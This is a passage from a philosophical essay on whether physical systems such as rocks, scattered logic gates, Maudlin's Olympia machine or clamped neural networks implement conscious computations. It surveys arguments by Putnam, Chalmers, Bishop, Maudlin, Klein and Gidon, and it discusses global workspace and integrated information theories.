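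Inputs allow the line of states to branch, but we can still find the computation in a much simpler system. Two machines could both output 0 for every number they receive, with only the second working out whether the number is prime first. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, we can label each possible record with the state that the second machine would have reached. On this definition, the first machine is testing for primes, a result Chalmers finds very odd.

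### Making the parts answer to each other

All of these tricks give the state of the whole system a single label. Chalmers therefore uses what he calls a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of smaller states, one for each part. Its table gives the next state of each part, which may depend on the present states of the others. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must change as the table requires for every combination of their states.

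A small example shows why relabelling no longer works. Suppose an automaton has two parts that each hold a bit, and at every step each part takes the other's previous bit. If they start at 0 and 1, they go to 1 and 0, then back to 0 and 1. Now suppose a rock has a reliable clock in each half. We can label the left clock's first three states 0, 1, 0 and the right clock's 1, 0, 1. As long as the two clocks keep time with each other, the rock's labelled states match the automaton's exactly.

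Then someone moves the right clock forward one tick, so the left half is in its first state and the right half is in its second, both labeled 0. Each clock next moves to a state labeled 1, but two parts that exchange a 0 for a 0 should stay at 0. Other labels wouldn't help unless every state had the same one, because the left half's next label has to depend on the right half's present label, and the left half responds only to its own clock.

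Like the two clocks, the scattered gates can match a run perfectly but stop matching if somebody changes one of them.

Chalmers finds a loophole in his definition. If every part of a system keeps a complete record of what all the parts have done, no combination of states will lead to a situation that already has the wrong label. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. A system with as many parts as a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second of brain time. Chalmers is still troubled that such a system would satisfy his definition, because it doesn't seem to have the right causal structure. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but leaves the details to others.

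He also admits that his definition may be too strict in another respect. Ordinary computers with virtual memory move data around, so one part of a program need not stay in one region of the machine. The definition may therefore exclude computers he wants to include, but this doesn't support the claim that a rock performs computations.

An observer can also legitimately find more than one computation in the same object. Chalmers points out that one computer can run two programs, and he would expect two minds if both programs were of the right kind. The forty gates are a problem because the observer finds so many computations by following her own choices and the coin tosses.

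### Rocks and scattered gates

A rock and a field of loose gates fail to implement the brain simulation for nearly opposite reasons. The atoms in a rock constantly push and pull on their neighbours, but they aren't organised so that a change in one leads to the changes in the rest that the simulation would require. The gates are much better parts, because each has two clearly different output states and follows the right truth table, but no law connects what one gate does with what another does next.

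Matching a rock to the computer takes an elaborate set of labels but no luck, because the labels are chosen after the event. The scattered gates can match it with only the ordinary labels, but this takes an enormous amount of luck. With forty gates and an observer who is free to choose the labels, a little luck and a slightly more elaborate set of labels are enough.

Putnam's argument is therefore less of a threat to the activity view than to computational functionalism. A rock is not doing what a computer or a brain does, however someone labels its states, so the activity view gives no reason to think that it has a toothache. The observer who chooses which scattered gates to count is a bigger problem for the activity view, because those gates really do go through the same states as the computer's gates, whichever ones the observer chooses. If the gates must stay the same for the whole minute,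 a defender of the view can reply that a field large enough to contain a match could not exist in the observable universe. But if the gates can change from step to step, the view again implies that there is a toothache in the payroll computers.

### Who did the computing?

Another way to exclude the rock is to ask how much computation it takes to produce the labels. Manheim (2024) points out in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* that Putnam's method would work equally well with a list of consecutive whole numbers, matching step 1 of the program to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on. Nobody would say that the numbers are running the program, and whoever wrote the steps beside them had to run it first.

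In the discussion that follows the essay, he applies this to a chess-playing waterfall, an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. To get a chess move from a waterfall, someone would have to translate the position on the board into an arrangement of water at the top, and translate the arrangement at the bottom back into a move. Falling water has nothing to do with chess, so to find translations that always gave good moves, they would have to work out the good moves themselves. With a real chess computer, a short list matching voltages to squares and pieces works for every position, and the machine works out the move. Similarly, when computer scientists compare two problems by translating one into the other, the translation is informative only if it is much easier than the problems themselves.

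Manheim also argues that matching every possible program to the whole numbers would require a general way of knowing in advance which programs eventually stop, which is known to be impossible. This objection is less convincing because the argument it targets may not need every program, as one commenter suggests. A minute of simulated toothache, for example, has a definite number of steps.

A more serious objection in the same discussion is that labels don't do anything. If computation is a physical process, it must take place in the rock (or the popcorn of Manheim's title), not in a table someone draws up later. A brain presumably didn't need anyone to write such a table before it could think. Manheim answers that reading off the results of an earlier computation is not the same as performing it. He says that a nerve signal takes milliseconds to reach his fingers, but this doesn't mean that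 his fingers are doing the thinking.

He is right about where the answers came from if someone builds the table. But a mapping can exist mathematically without anyone having built it, so we can't use the builder's effort to decide whether the rock is computing. The length of the mapping is a better test. If a short rule that doesn't contain the answers can link an object's states to those of a program, the answers must come from somewhere else, usually the object.

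This test excludes the rock but not the scattered gates. Their mapping is as short as the computer's, because each gate stands for its counterpart, high voltage is 1 and low voltage is 0. The cosmic rays supply the information that, for the rock, Putnam put into his labels. To exclude both, a test has to depend on whether the match was reliable, or on what would have happened if something had been different.

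### Accepting every mapping, or weighing them

One argument for accepting every mapping, however contrived, starts from the premise that whether something is conscious doesn't depend on who is looking at it. Suppose a crowd looks at the outputs of the forty gates, and each person has a different list of gates to read in reverse, with 1 as 0 and 0 as 1. There are 2⁴⁰ possible lists, about 1.1 trillion, and the crowd includes one person for each. Exactly one list will produce any given pattern of forty bits. If the person with that list has correctly found a state of a conscious program, that state is there for everybody, and so are the states of other programs that people in the crowd find.

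Her list fits one step, but if she has to keep using it, it will fit the next step only by luck. The rock avoids this problem because it never repeats a state, so a single list can deal with each moment separately. Even then, the list fits only one run, and Chalmers and Putnam disagree about whether that is enough. The argument assumes that the person with the right list has found a computation, but she has shown only that her list fits.

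Putnam and Searle use permissive mappings to discredit computational theories. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, is more willing to accept what such mappings imply. He treats all physical processes as computations and consciousness as intrinsic to computation, and he accepts that this is a kind of panpsychism. But he also thinks that different computations may have very different kinds of consciousness, some too alien for us to imagine, so a rock could be conscious in his sense without having human experiences such as a toothache.

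Whether it also has the toothache depends on how seriously we take the strange labels. In an essay on the site Reducing Suffering, he suggests weighting different interpretations of a physical system by how simple and reliable they are, how well they hold up when circumstances change, and other factors. The interpretation of a rock as a brain would do badly on all of these. The scattered gates would do well on simplicity but badly on reliability and on holding up under change, so their weight would depend on how much simplicity counts.

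Weighing makes sense if Tomasik is right that consciousness is something we attribute to systems rather than a basic feature of the world, since people can attribute it to different degrees. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the gates are in pain will find weighing harder to accept, because they would want to know what a toothache with a weight of one in a million is like, or whether the weight only measures our confidence that the gates are in pain.

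Lanier is suspicious of attempts to pick out the best interpretation because he thinks they involve a hidden step that needs human guidance, beginning with choosing which piece of the universe to interpret. He adds that finding one computer in a meteor shower takes a very large search, and finding the best one would take a limitless search through all of them. The first point is good, and the forty gates illustrate it, because choosing the piece was most of the observer's work. The second shows only that we might never identify the best interpretation, which could still exist.

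### States that belong to the system

Kanai and Ma try to remove the observer's choices altogether. They think consciousness requires *intrinsic realization* as well as implementing a computation, because someone might use a clever code to find the computation in a system to which it doesn't really belong. Intrinsic realization means that the states matched to the computation must be the system's own, so that each is a real distinction in the system that affects how it behaves when disturbed.

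They give five conditions for dividing a system's physical states into groups that meet this standard. Physical processes inside the system must produce the changes from one group to another. Interventions must have systematic effects on those changes and on whatever an experimenter can measure. Renaming the variables must leave the structure unchanged, as swapping 0 and 1 does in the four-gate circuit. Each group must be defined by its causal role, not by a meaning someone has given it. Lastly, the present group, together with any input or intervention, must determine the next group.

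Putnam's labels fail the last of these conditions. If somebody warms the rock at 12:02, it leaves the path that he labelled, and we can no longer predict what it will do from knowing that it was in A. The clock and dial do better, because each labelled state reliably leads to the right next one, but they seem to fail the condition about causal roles. If the clock's first and third states are both labelled A, they share that label only because of the automaton somebody had in mind, and not because of anything in the rock.

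In the scattered gates, by contrast, 0 and 1 are real distinctions rather than artificial states imposed from outside, and each gate's own mechanism produces them from its inputs. The gates therefore intrinsically realize a collection of separate NANDs. They fall short of the brain simulation because they lack the dependence between gates.

This account gives reasonable results but leaves some decisions open. It counts only "admissible" interventions, which Kanai and Ma explain as those belonging to the system's own physical organisation. Changing one bit in a computer is clearly admissible and hitting it with a hammer presumably isn't, but there will be cases in between. They also allow that a system may have its own states at several levels of detail, and they treat which of these matter for consciousness as a separate question.

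### Fixing the input

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, tries to defend a version of Putnam's argument that needs only a single run. He borrows an example from Alan Turing, a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless somebody applies a brake. A lamp lights if the wheel stops at one of its three positions. The table for this machine branches because the next position depends on the brake. But if we know that the brake stays off for six seconds, the branches disappear, and the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.

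A counter such as a car's milometer can match that series. We label its first and fourth readings "position 1", its second and fifth "position 2", and its third and sixth "position 3". The counter would have kept counting if someone had applied the brake, so it doesn't implement the wheel's full table. Bishop accepts this and claims only that the counter goes through the same computational states as the wheel did on that occasion, so he also doesn't need Chalmers's impossibly large records.

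He then imagines a robot looking at a red square for a fixed time, running a program that is supposed to give it experiences. Because its input is settled in advance, the program goes through a single sequence of states, and a counter or any other open physical system can match that sequence if its states are labelled suitably. Bishop argues that if going through those states was enough to give the robot an experience of red, the counter must have had that experience too. He thinks nobody should accept this form of panpsychism, so he rejects the idea that running a program could produce experience.

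Chalmers can agree that the counter matches the robot's trace and still deny that the counter has an experience, because the robot would have responded to a green square and the counter would not. To defeat this reply, Bishop has to show that the robot's unused responses don't affect what it experiences while looking at red. If he can, computational functionalists will find it hard to deny experience to the scattered gates, which match the computer's run gate by gate without needing the strange labels.

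## Do possibilities that never happen matter?

Bishop's milometer and the scattered gates would both have failed to respond correctly if their inputs had been different. Most computational functionalists would therefore deny that either has an experience. But the robot looked at a red square the whole time, and every scattered gate received the bits it needed. It is hard to see how responses to inputs that never occurred could determine whether there was an experience.

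### Deleting the unused parts of a program

Bishop compares two robots to argue that possibilities that never happen can't affect experience. The first runs a program that copies the fine organisation of a conscious system, and it could respond to anything its camera picked up. The second goes through the same states in the same order but can do nothing else. Both face a red square throughout. Bishop deletes the branches that the first robot's program doesn't take, one by one, until the robot is a copy of the second. It reports a red square the whole time. If it starts with a vivid experience of red and ends with none, then at some point its experience changed because someone deleted instructions it was never going to use. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that the two robots have the same experience.

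Bishop models this argument on Chalmers's series of half-silicon people. Chalmers replies on his website that the same reasoning doesn't apply to Bishop's robot. Joe, the person in Chalmers's series, keeps all his beliefs as chips replace his neurons, so it would be very strange for him to be wrong about what he feels. But deleting the robot's branches turns it into a wind-up toy, and its beliefs plausibly disappear along with them.

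Bishop answers the objection that the second robot doesn't respond to what it sees. Suppose a fault in the first robot's frame store, the memory that holds the latest camera image, leaves a red square there permanently. The robot will report red whatever is in front of it. But its program hasn't changed and reads the same numbers as before, so Bishop argues that its experience should stay the same too. Chalmers accepts that such a robot could be conscious and compares it to a blind person. He says what matters is whether the processes behind the camera can still respond to one another. He thinks it most plausible that a sighted human and a blind human are conscious, and that a humanoid programmed to go through one fixed series of brain states is not.

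He is right about the frame store. If somebody changed the numbers in the faulty memory, the robot would report another colour, and the stripped-down robot would not. But this doesn't explain how deleting an unused instruction could dim an experience. Chalmers admits that it is hard to see how, and adds that it is hard to see how *any* physical property could produce consciousness. If the connection is contingent, as he believes, it might involve what a system is disposed to do as well as what it is doing. That makes the idea possible, but his only positive reason for believing it is that it fits what most people would say about cases like the wind-up humanoid.

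Bishop's series of deletions also ends too early to support his argument. Deleting branches leaves a robot whose processor and memory still hold particular values at each step. A milometer or a rock matches that robot only under Putnam's labels, so someone could accept every deletion and still deny that the rock sees red.

### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin's machine raises the same problem without relying on labels. Maudlin asked how little a machine could physically do while still running a program that is supposed to make it conscious.

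He begins with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine, perhaps as large as the solar system, that runs the program in the ordinary way. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each of which holds one bit by being full or empty. She reads a trough by lowering a float into it and changes it by filling or draining it. Suppose that when she runs the program on a certain tape for a certain number of steps, she has a toothache.

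Maudlin then lines up the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. If she visits a trough twice, he places a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so they always hold the same bit. Klara now runs straight along the row from left to right.

A far simpler machine could make the same changes to the troughs. An arm carrying a hose travels along the row. The hose fills each trough Klara would have filled, and the arm strikes a rod to open the drain of each one she would have emptied. At the other troughs, a barrier diverts the water. The arm does the same things whatever is in the troughs at the start, so the most it could be computing is a *constant function*, which gives the same output for every input. Someone who explains minds by their computational structure can hardly accept that computing a constant function is enough for a toothache.

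The last step makes the machine respond correctly to other tapes. Maudlin puts a float at each trough and latches it at the level the water will have if everything goes as it did in Klara's run. The arm releases the latch as it passes, and the float moves only if the water is at a different level. If it moves, it pulls a chain attached to a block of wood that jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would have reached at that step. The chain pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the arm. There is a copy for every trough on the route and one more to carry on when the arm reaches the end.

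Olympia consists of the arm, the floats and all the copies of Klara. It responds to every possible tape as the program requires. On the original tape, though, no float moves, the chains hang slack, and every copy of Klara stays still throughout.

A small version can be made from the XOR circuit. When A is 1 and B is 0, the four gates output 1, 0, 1, 1. Suppose a box contains four lamps that light up in that pattern, and a detector connected to A and B. For any other pair of inputs, the detector turns off the lamps and turns on a real XOR circuit. The box then gives the right answer for all four pairs. If someone cuts the cable from the detector to the circuit and the lamps, the box is right for only two pairs, because its last lamp always shows 1. But when A is 1 and B is 0, the circuit stays off with or without the cut.

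Maudlin's argument can be set out as five premises that cannot all be true:

1. Anything that runs the toothache program through the right steps has a toothache.
2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
3. Two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experience over that period.
4. Olympia runs the program when the Klaras are attached, and the arm without them carries out no nontrivial computation.
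5. Detaching the Klaras makes no difference to the physical activity when Olympia runs on the original tape.

The first and fourth premises imply that Olympia has a toothache. The second and fourth imply that the arm without the Klaras has none. The third and fifth imply that either both have one or neither does.

Maudlin uses a pinball table to defend the fifth premise, which may look like a trick because a vast amount of machinery disappears. A ball released from the same place at the same speed follows the same path every time. Removing some pins that the ball never goes near changes where it would have gone after a different release, but not its actual path or the physicist's explanation of that path.

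He also describes two changes to Olympia that are much smaller than removing the Klaras. In one, somebody hangs a thin strip of metal between the gear teeth of each Klara. The strips touch nothing, but if a chain released a Klara, its gears would jam. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. Nothing happens when they become too weak. In both cases Olympia can no longer respond correctly to other tapes, so computational functionalists have to say that the toothache has gone.

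### What Maudlin gives up

Maudlin rejects the first premise. He thinks running a program can't be enough for consciousness, though computation of some kind may still be necessary.

Maudlin suggests that people find the argument about replacing neurons with chips persuasive because the same pattern of electrical activity continues in the new material. We could then replace the electrical pulses with pulses of water in pipes, as long as each part still acts on the next. Olympia requires a further step, in which nothing has to pass between two parts. An intact chain carries information about a trough even when it hangs slack, because it *would* have moved if the water had been at another level, while a rusted chain carries none. Maudlin says that at this stage computational theories have left out what made functionalism attractive, its attention to the causes of what a system does.

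Maudlin applies the point to brains as well. Two recordings of every neuron in someone's brain could be exactly alike even if, between the recordings, a synapse that had played no part in the activity was cut. He says computational functionalists must allow that the person may have been conscious during the first recording but not the second.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because a brain that has lost one unused connection can still respond properly to almost everything it could before. In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) argues that a system can implement a program that runs on some possible inputs and not on others. On that account, an episode of computing depends on changes in the material that carries it out and doesn't need spare structure. Cutting the synapse would only reduce the range of inputs the brain can handle. Olympia's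 metal strips are a harder case because they remove every alternative at once.

### Counting the idle parts

Chalmers rejects the third premise, the activity view. So does Maloney (1999) in *Re: Implementation*, a post to an email list discussing Maudlin's paper. Maloney credits Jacques Mallah with the point that one has to consider the entire physical system to determine what it computes, including the parts that don't interact during a particular run. On this view, the metal strips change the machine and therefore its program.

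Maudlin agrees that possibilities that never happen change the program, but he doubts that they change an experience such as a toothache. Maloney infers the change in experience from the change in program by assuming that consciousness is computational. Maloney also says that Maudlin would have to show that physical processes can never carry out a computation. This is a mistake, because Maudlin accepts that they can and denies only that carrying out a computation is enough for experience.

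Maloney's objection to the troughs is stronger. Their order had nothing to do with the toothache in Klara, but in Olympia it records that one run. He compares this to defining a rock's states after the event. The comparison is fair for the arm alone, but not for the whole of Olympia, which would respond correctly to tapes nobody has tried. Maloney also points out that programs range continuously from those that can handle any input to those that break on all inputs but one.

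Mallah allows that a machine that breaks on all other inputs may still be computing something if it checks each step, which playback does not do. Olympia's floats check the water even with the strips in place, but the result never affects what the arm does next. The scattered gates check nothing, since N2 would take the 1 it happened to receive whatever N1 had output.

In *Conscious Computations*, the philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle compares Olympia to a multiplying machine. If one of the two numbers given to the machine is always 0, the output is always 0, and the parts that would have multiplied 6 by 7 never move. It then behaves just like a machine that can only output 0, yet nobody concludes that machines can't multiply. Hardcastle says that a particular multiplication depends only on what the machine does at the time, while running a *multiplication program* also depends on what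 it would have done with other numbers. Likewise, she says, having a conscious state depends on present activity, but being a conscious system also requires the ability to have other states.

She therefore accepts that Maudlin's arm has the experience even without the extra machinery, though she wouldn't call it a conscious system. She says that if the wind blew the leaves in her backyard into a configuration that mimicked her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have that experience. On her view, the scattered gates would certainly have had the toothache.

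Hardcastle presents this as a way of keeping all of Maudlin's theses, but in effect it gives up the second premise, because the arm carries out only a trivial computation. Her distinction also does little to make the result easier to accept, because there would still be a toothache in a heap of leaves, whether or not we called the leaves a conscious system. Most people think there is a fact about whether something was in pain, though it may not matter whether we say that a machine multiplied 5 by 0 or just produced a 0.

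### Is Olympia really running the program?

The fourth premise is also open to question. In *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), Barnes argues that a system is computing only if its input is an active cause of the computing, and that Olympia doesn't meet this condition. When Klara reads a trough, whether the water lifts her float determines which way her gears turn. In Olympia, the rods and barriers determine what the arm does, and the bits on the tape contribute nothing.

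Maudlin might reply that the water does something, because it holds the float up when the latch opens at a full trough, and without it the float would have dropped. But this only keeps the Klaras out of the way. The water in one trough still has no influence on whether the arm fills the next.

Computational functionalists can keep the first three premises if they accept Barnes's condition, which makes the definition of computation stricter. A computer must both respond correctly to other inputs and work through the right causes when it runs. Maudlin wants a theory of mind to include both requirements, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the combination "computation".

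Klein returned to the question in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015). He grants that Olympia computes but classes her with Turing's *oracle machines*. An oracle machine has an extra device, the oracle, that supplies answers the machine doesn't have to work out. Klein thinks machines that only reproduce a preprogrammed series of changes belong in this class, even if they would behave like ordinary Turing machines under other conditions, because in his view a machine's basic operations are the simplest places where someone can intervene in its working.

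If somebody stops Klara at step 50 and turns a gear to put her in a different state, she will carry on from that state according to her table. Olympia's state at step 50 is just the arm's position over the fiftieth trough, so nobody can change that state without moving the arm, unless they set one of the Klaras going. The two machines therefore respond differently to some interference, even though they respond alike to every tape. If the right computation has to include the right basic operations, Olympia isn't a counterexample. The same requirement excludes the scattered gates, because changing one never leads to the later changes that the program requires.

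Both replies depend on making computational functionalism less abstract than Maudlin's version, which he defined only in terms of inputs, outputs and a table of states.

Standish questions the fifth premise, that the attached Klaras are idle. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that physically could happen does happen in some branch of reality. In some branches the water is at a different level, a float moves, and a Klara starts up. Olympia with the metal strips would jam in those branches, so the two machines behave differently across all the branches taken together.

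If this reply works, it also counts against the scattered gates, because rays strike them differently in other branches, and in almost all of those branches the gates depart from the program. But the reply depends on a disputed interpretation of physics. It also makes a toothache depend on events in branches that no longer have contact with ours, which seems at least as strange as making it depend on a strip of metal that touches nothing. Standish doesn't think the reply saves the ordinary view that matter produces minds. A reality with so many branches would contain every possible human experience, and he concludes that the underlying hardware would then explain nothing about what anyone observes.

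He offers another solution, which doesn't require many worlds. Perhaps a computation is conscious only if it receives input from an environment that isn't itself a computation. A program with a fixed tape, like Olympia's, would then never be conscious. He points out that a dreaming brain still gets random input from noise at its own synapses, so dreams need not be an exception. The suggestion doesn't exclude the scattered gates, which receive only random input.

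### A clamp that injects no current

Olympia is a machine nobody could build, but in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum get a similar result by applying standard laboratory equipment to a simulated brain of five neurons.

The neurons, *a* to *e*, represent the visual cortex, and each receives connections from three of the others. Two input nodes represent the relay between the eyes and the cortex. Green light switches on both nodes, which drive *a* and *b*, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on only one node, and a single neuron fires. Gidon and his colleagues call this a hue computation. They use the network to stand in for whatever computation the reader thinks is enough for consciousness, and don't suggest that five simulated neurons see anything.

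They recorded the voltage of every neuron during green light and played the recording back in two ways. A *feedforward* replay overwrites each neuron's voltage, much as in the thought experiment they published in 2022. A *feedback* replay works like the correctors on the four-gate circuit, using a voltage clamp that injects current only when a neuron's voltage departs from the recording.

| Light | Neurons that fire with the clamp off | Neurons that fire with the clamp on | What the clamp injects |
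|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All five | The current that both input nodes would have supplied |
| Red | Only *b* | All five | The input missing from *a* |
| Green | All five | All five | Nothing |

With green light, the clamp has nothing to correct. The input nodes drive *a* and *b*, these drive the other neurons, and every signal travels as it would without the clamp. But the network can no longer do anything else, because all five neurons would still have fired if the light had been red. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a *counterfactual eraser* because it removes the alternatives without changing what happens.

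They describe the paradox by comparing two cases in which the amplifier does nothing to the neurons. When the amplifier is off, a functionalist who accepts the hue computation as conscious says that the subject sees green. When it is on and the light is green, the computation is reduced to a single fixed sequence, so the same functionalist has to say that the experience has changed or perhaps disappeared.

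Where the alternatives disappear also matters. If the subject wore glasses that turned every colour green, red light would no longer get a different response, but the computation in the cortex would be intact and so would the experience. The glasses are like Bishop's faulty frame store. A functionalist has to say that the glasses are harmless and the clamp is not, even though brain activity is the same with either.

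One reply is that the clamp is part of the system. It is a powered device with an electrode in every neuron, and it constantly measures voltages and compares them with a recording, so adding it to a brain adds a great deal of working machinery. Gidon and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the clamp seems external but belongs to the machine's *transition function*, the rule that takes the machine from one state to the next, because the machine no longer follows its old rule when the clamp is on.

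That seems right, and it makes the paradox less sharp than the phrase "doing nothing" suggests. Turning on the amplifier doesn't change the neurons, but it does change the larger system that contains them. The activity view alone doesn't determine whether this affects the experience, because the amplifier's measurements are also physical activity. A defender of the view has to decide whether those measurements are part of the activity that matters, and can reasonably say that an experience of green depends on the neurons and not on a meter whose readings happen to match their activity.

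The same reply doesn't work for Olympia, because Maudlin's strips of metal measure nothing and use no power. They are part of the machine only in the sense that the unused pins are part of the pinball table.

In a living brain, the clamp would always be injecting a little current. Neurons are noisy, so their voltages would keep drifting from the recording, and Gidon and colleagues say the clamp would cancel the new noise and restore the recorded noise. It could stay idle only in a simulation. They also say that how much the clamp changes the computation depends on how many of the computation's possible states it cuts off, so a functionalist could describe the loss as a matter of degree.

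Gidon and colleagues compare their clamp to a device in a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the thought experiment, a man named Jones is about to do something immoral. Without his knowledge, somebody has put a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device never activates. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible because he acted for his own reasons, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Gidon and colleagues imagine using their clamp as the device. A functionalist might then have to say that Jones acted voluntarily but with less consciousness than usual, or none.

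According to integrated information theory, possibilities matter even if they never happen. The theory implies that a brain could be conscious with every neuron silent, and that the clamp would greatly reduce a brain's consciousness even if it never altered the brain's firing. Gidon and colleagues suggest instead that the possibilities that matter are those built into the brain's material and dynamics, which nobody can erase without physically changing the brain.

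### Two requirements

We might require a conscious system's parts to cause each other's activity during the run, or we might require the system to be able to respond correctly to inputs it doesn't receive. The clamped network meets only the first requirement. Under green light its neurons drive one another, but they would have responded wrongly to red. Olympia meets only the second, because it would have responded correctly to any tape, but during the toothache no trough influences what the arm does at the next one.

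| System | Parts drive each other during the run | Would respond correctly to other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Yes | Yes |
| Clamped network under green light | Yes | No |
| Olympia with working Klaras | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Olympia with metal strips | Hardly at all | No |
| Scattered gates | No | No |

These two requirements are easy to confuse because people usually find a cause by changing something and seeing what else changes. The doorbell with a backup timer meets one requirement without the other, and so does the four-gate circuit with correctors. When A is 1 and B is 0, N1's output travels along its wire and helps to make N2 output 0. If someone forced N1 to 0, the corrector on N2 would still hold N2 at 0, so this test would miss N1's real influence on N2.

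Switching off the corrector on N2 reveals N1's influence immediately, because N2 starts to follow N1 again. With the scattered gates, N2 will never respond to N1, however many devices someone switches off and whichever gates she holds fixed, because there is no wire between them whose influence a backup could be hiding.

Maudlin's strips and Bishop's deletions cast doubt on the second requirement. If they are right, the fact that the scattered gates would have mishandled inputs they never received isn't a good reason to deny that they had a toothache. That doesn't show that they had one, because the gates also fail the first requirement, which these arguments barely affect. The arguments are powerful because the changes they describe make no difference to what happens during the run. Hanging a strip of metal between two gear teeth neither adds nor removes any event in which one part acts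 on another. But cutting the wire from N1 to N2 and letting a cosmic ray supply the bit removes the pulse that would have travelled between the gates and adds the arrival of an unrelated particle, even though both gates change state as they would have done with the wire intact.

Maudlin draws a similar conclusion about the scattered brain in Zuboff's story. He says a neuron counts as a particular neuron in the pattern because of its role, which is defined by what acts on it and what it acts on. If a surgeon swaps two neurons in someone's brain, the old pattern continues only if each fires when the other used to. Once the connections are gone, the neurons have no roles, so in Maudlin's view there is no pattern of the relevant kind.

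When A is 1 and B is 0, two of the four gates, N3 and OUT, both receive 0 and 1 and output 1. In the circuit, we can tell them apart because N3 feeds OUT. Once they are in separate rooms, the only difference is which one somebody has decided to call N3. A defender of the activity view can say that two gates in matching states are enough, whatever we call them, but the same freedom in matching gates to roles led to the conclusion that the payroll computers had a toothache.

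The scattered gates are excluded because they never act on each other, not because of the distance between them. Maudlin imagines a computer that takes one step every thousand years and spends 999 of those years in pieces, with its parts far apart, until someone reassembles it for the next step. He finds it very odd that such a machine could have a toothache lasting billions of years, but he can't turn that oddness into an objection. Unlike the scattered gates, this computer's parts act on each other whenever it takes a step.

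Someone could therefore accept everything Maudlin says about Olympia and still deny that the scattered gates are conscious. She would require that the parts of a mind act on each other, but give little weight to what those parts would have done on another occasion. She would still have to say how much interaction is needed, and of what kind, since even a row of falling dominoes meets this requirement. She would also have to say whether a signal counts if it makes no difference to the result, like the 1 that N3 sends to OUT along a working wire in the XOR run.

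## Must the simple operations be integrated?

The requirement that the parts of a mind act on each other rules out the scattered gates but not a row of falling dominoes. Several scientific theories of consciousness are stricter and require simple operations to combine in a particular way.

The four-gate exclusive-or (XOR) circuit combines its operations by using one gate's output as another's input, as when N1 feeds N2, and by bringing separate results together, as when N2 and N3 both feed OUT. OUT can therefore depend on A and B even though neither is wired directly to it. But signals only travel forwards, so OUT has no effect on N1, N2 or N3.

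The latch, a memory circuit made of two NAND gates, also has feedback. While both external inputs are 1, each gate outputs the opposite of the other's output. If the first outputs 1, the second outputs 0, which keeps the first at 1. The latch holds its bit because each gate's earlier output feeds back to it through the other gate.

### Workspaces and feedback

*Global workspace theory* describes the mind as a set of specialised processors that compete to put information into a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to all the processors, and the theory holds that this broadcast makes the information conscious. This requires many results to converge on the workspace and signals to return from it to the processors. *Recurrent processing theory* emphasises feedback, for example from later stages of vision to earlier ones.

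During their lucky run, the scattered gates would match the computer even when it broadcast something. But a different particle would have delivered each bit, so the gates would not have broadcast anything.

It is less clear how much broadcasting or feedback would be enough. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, discusses a suggestion that a small recurrent workspace with two more neurons attached meets the criteria of workspace theory. Supporters of the theory generally deny that such a network would be conscious, but they haven't agreed on what it lacks. Albantakis objects to adding a minimum size to the theory merely to avoid this result, because the addition would explain nothing. She helped develop a rival theory, but her objection is fair.

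Theorists also disagree about whether a workspace is a kind of wiring or a kind of function. On a purely functional reading, even a giant lookup table could have a workspace if it gave the right answers. The scattered gates don't have one on either reading, because they have no wiring and would give the wrong answers to almost any other input.

### From one experience to one system

Albantakis's own theory is *integrated information theory* (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created. It measures how far a system's operations combine. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call the theory uniquely ambitious because it offers a formula for the amount and character of consciousness in any physical system.

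IIT starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, including unity. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give the example of seeing the word HONEYMOON on a blank page. This is a single experience, not one of HONEY on the left plus another of MOON on the right. They conclude that whatever underlies the experience must also be a whole that doesn't divide into independent parts.

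Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, published in a journal in 2023. They call the step from experience to its physical basis an inference to a good explanation. This is not a proof, so someone could accept that experience is unified without accepting that its physical basis must be.

The physical side of the theory rests on *cause-effect power*, the ability both to be affected and to have effects. A conscious system must have this power over itself, so its previous state must affect its present state, and its present state must affect its next one. To measure this power, an investigator would hold everything outside the system fixed, put the system into each of its possible states, and record the probability of each next state. The calculation weights all starting states equally, including those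 that never occur on their own. A lucky run can't raise the score, because luck only affects which states occur, and the score depends on what would follow each state if someone set it by hand.

### A calculation with two gates

The full formula is long, but a simplified measure shows the main idea. Suppose each of two gates copies the other's last output. If they are now in state (1,0), they will move to (0,1) with certainty. Now replace the signal on each link with a coin toss. Each gate is equally likely to output 0 or 1, so the chance of reaching (0,1) falls to 1/4. The loss is the base-2 logarithm of the first chance divided by the second:

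log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

If the gates have no links and stray particles supply their inputs, the chance that they move to (0,1) is 1/4. There are no links to replace, so the chance stays at 1/4 and the loss is log₂ 1, which is 0. The loss is 0 even when the gates happen to move to (0,1).

The latch also loses 2 bits. When both outside inputs are 1, it is certain to stay in state (1,0), but coin tosses on its two links would reduce the chance of staying there to 1/4.

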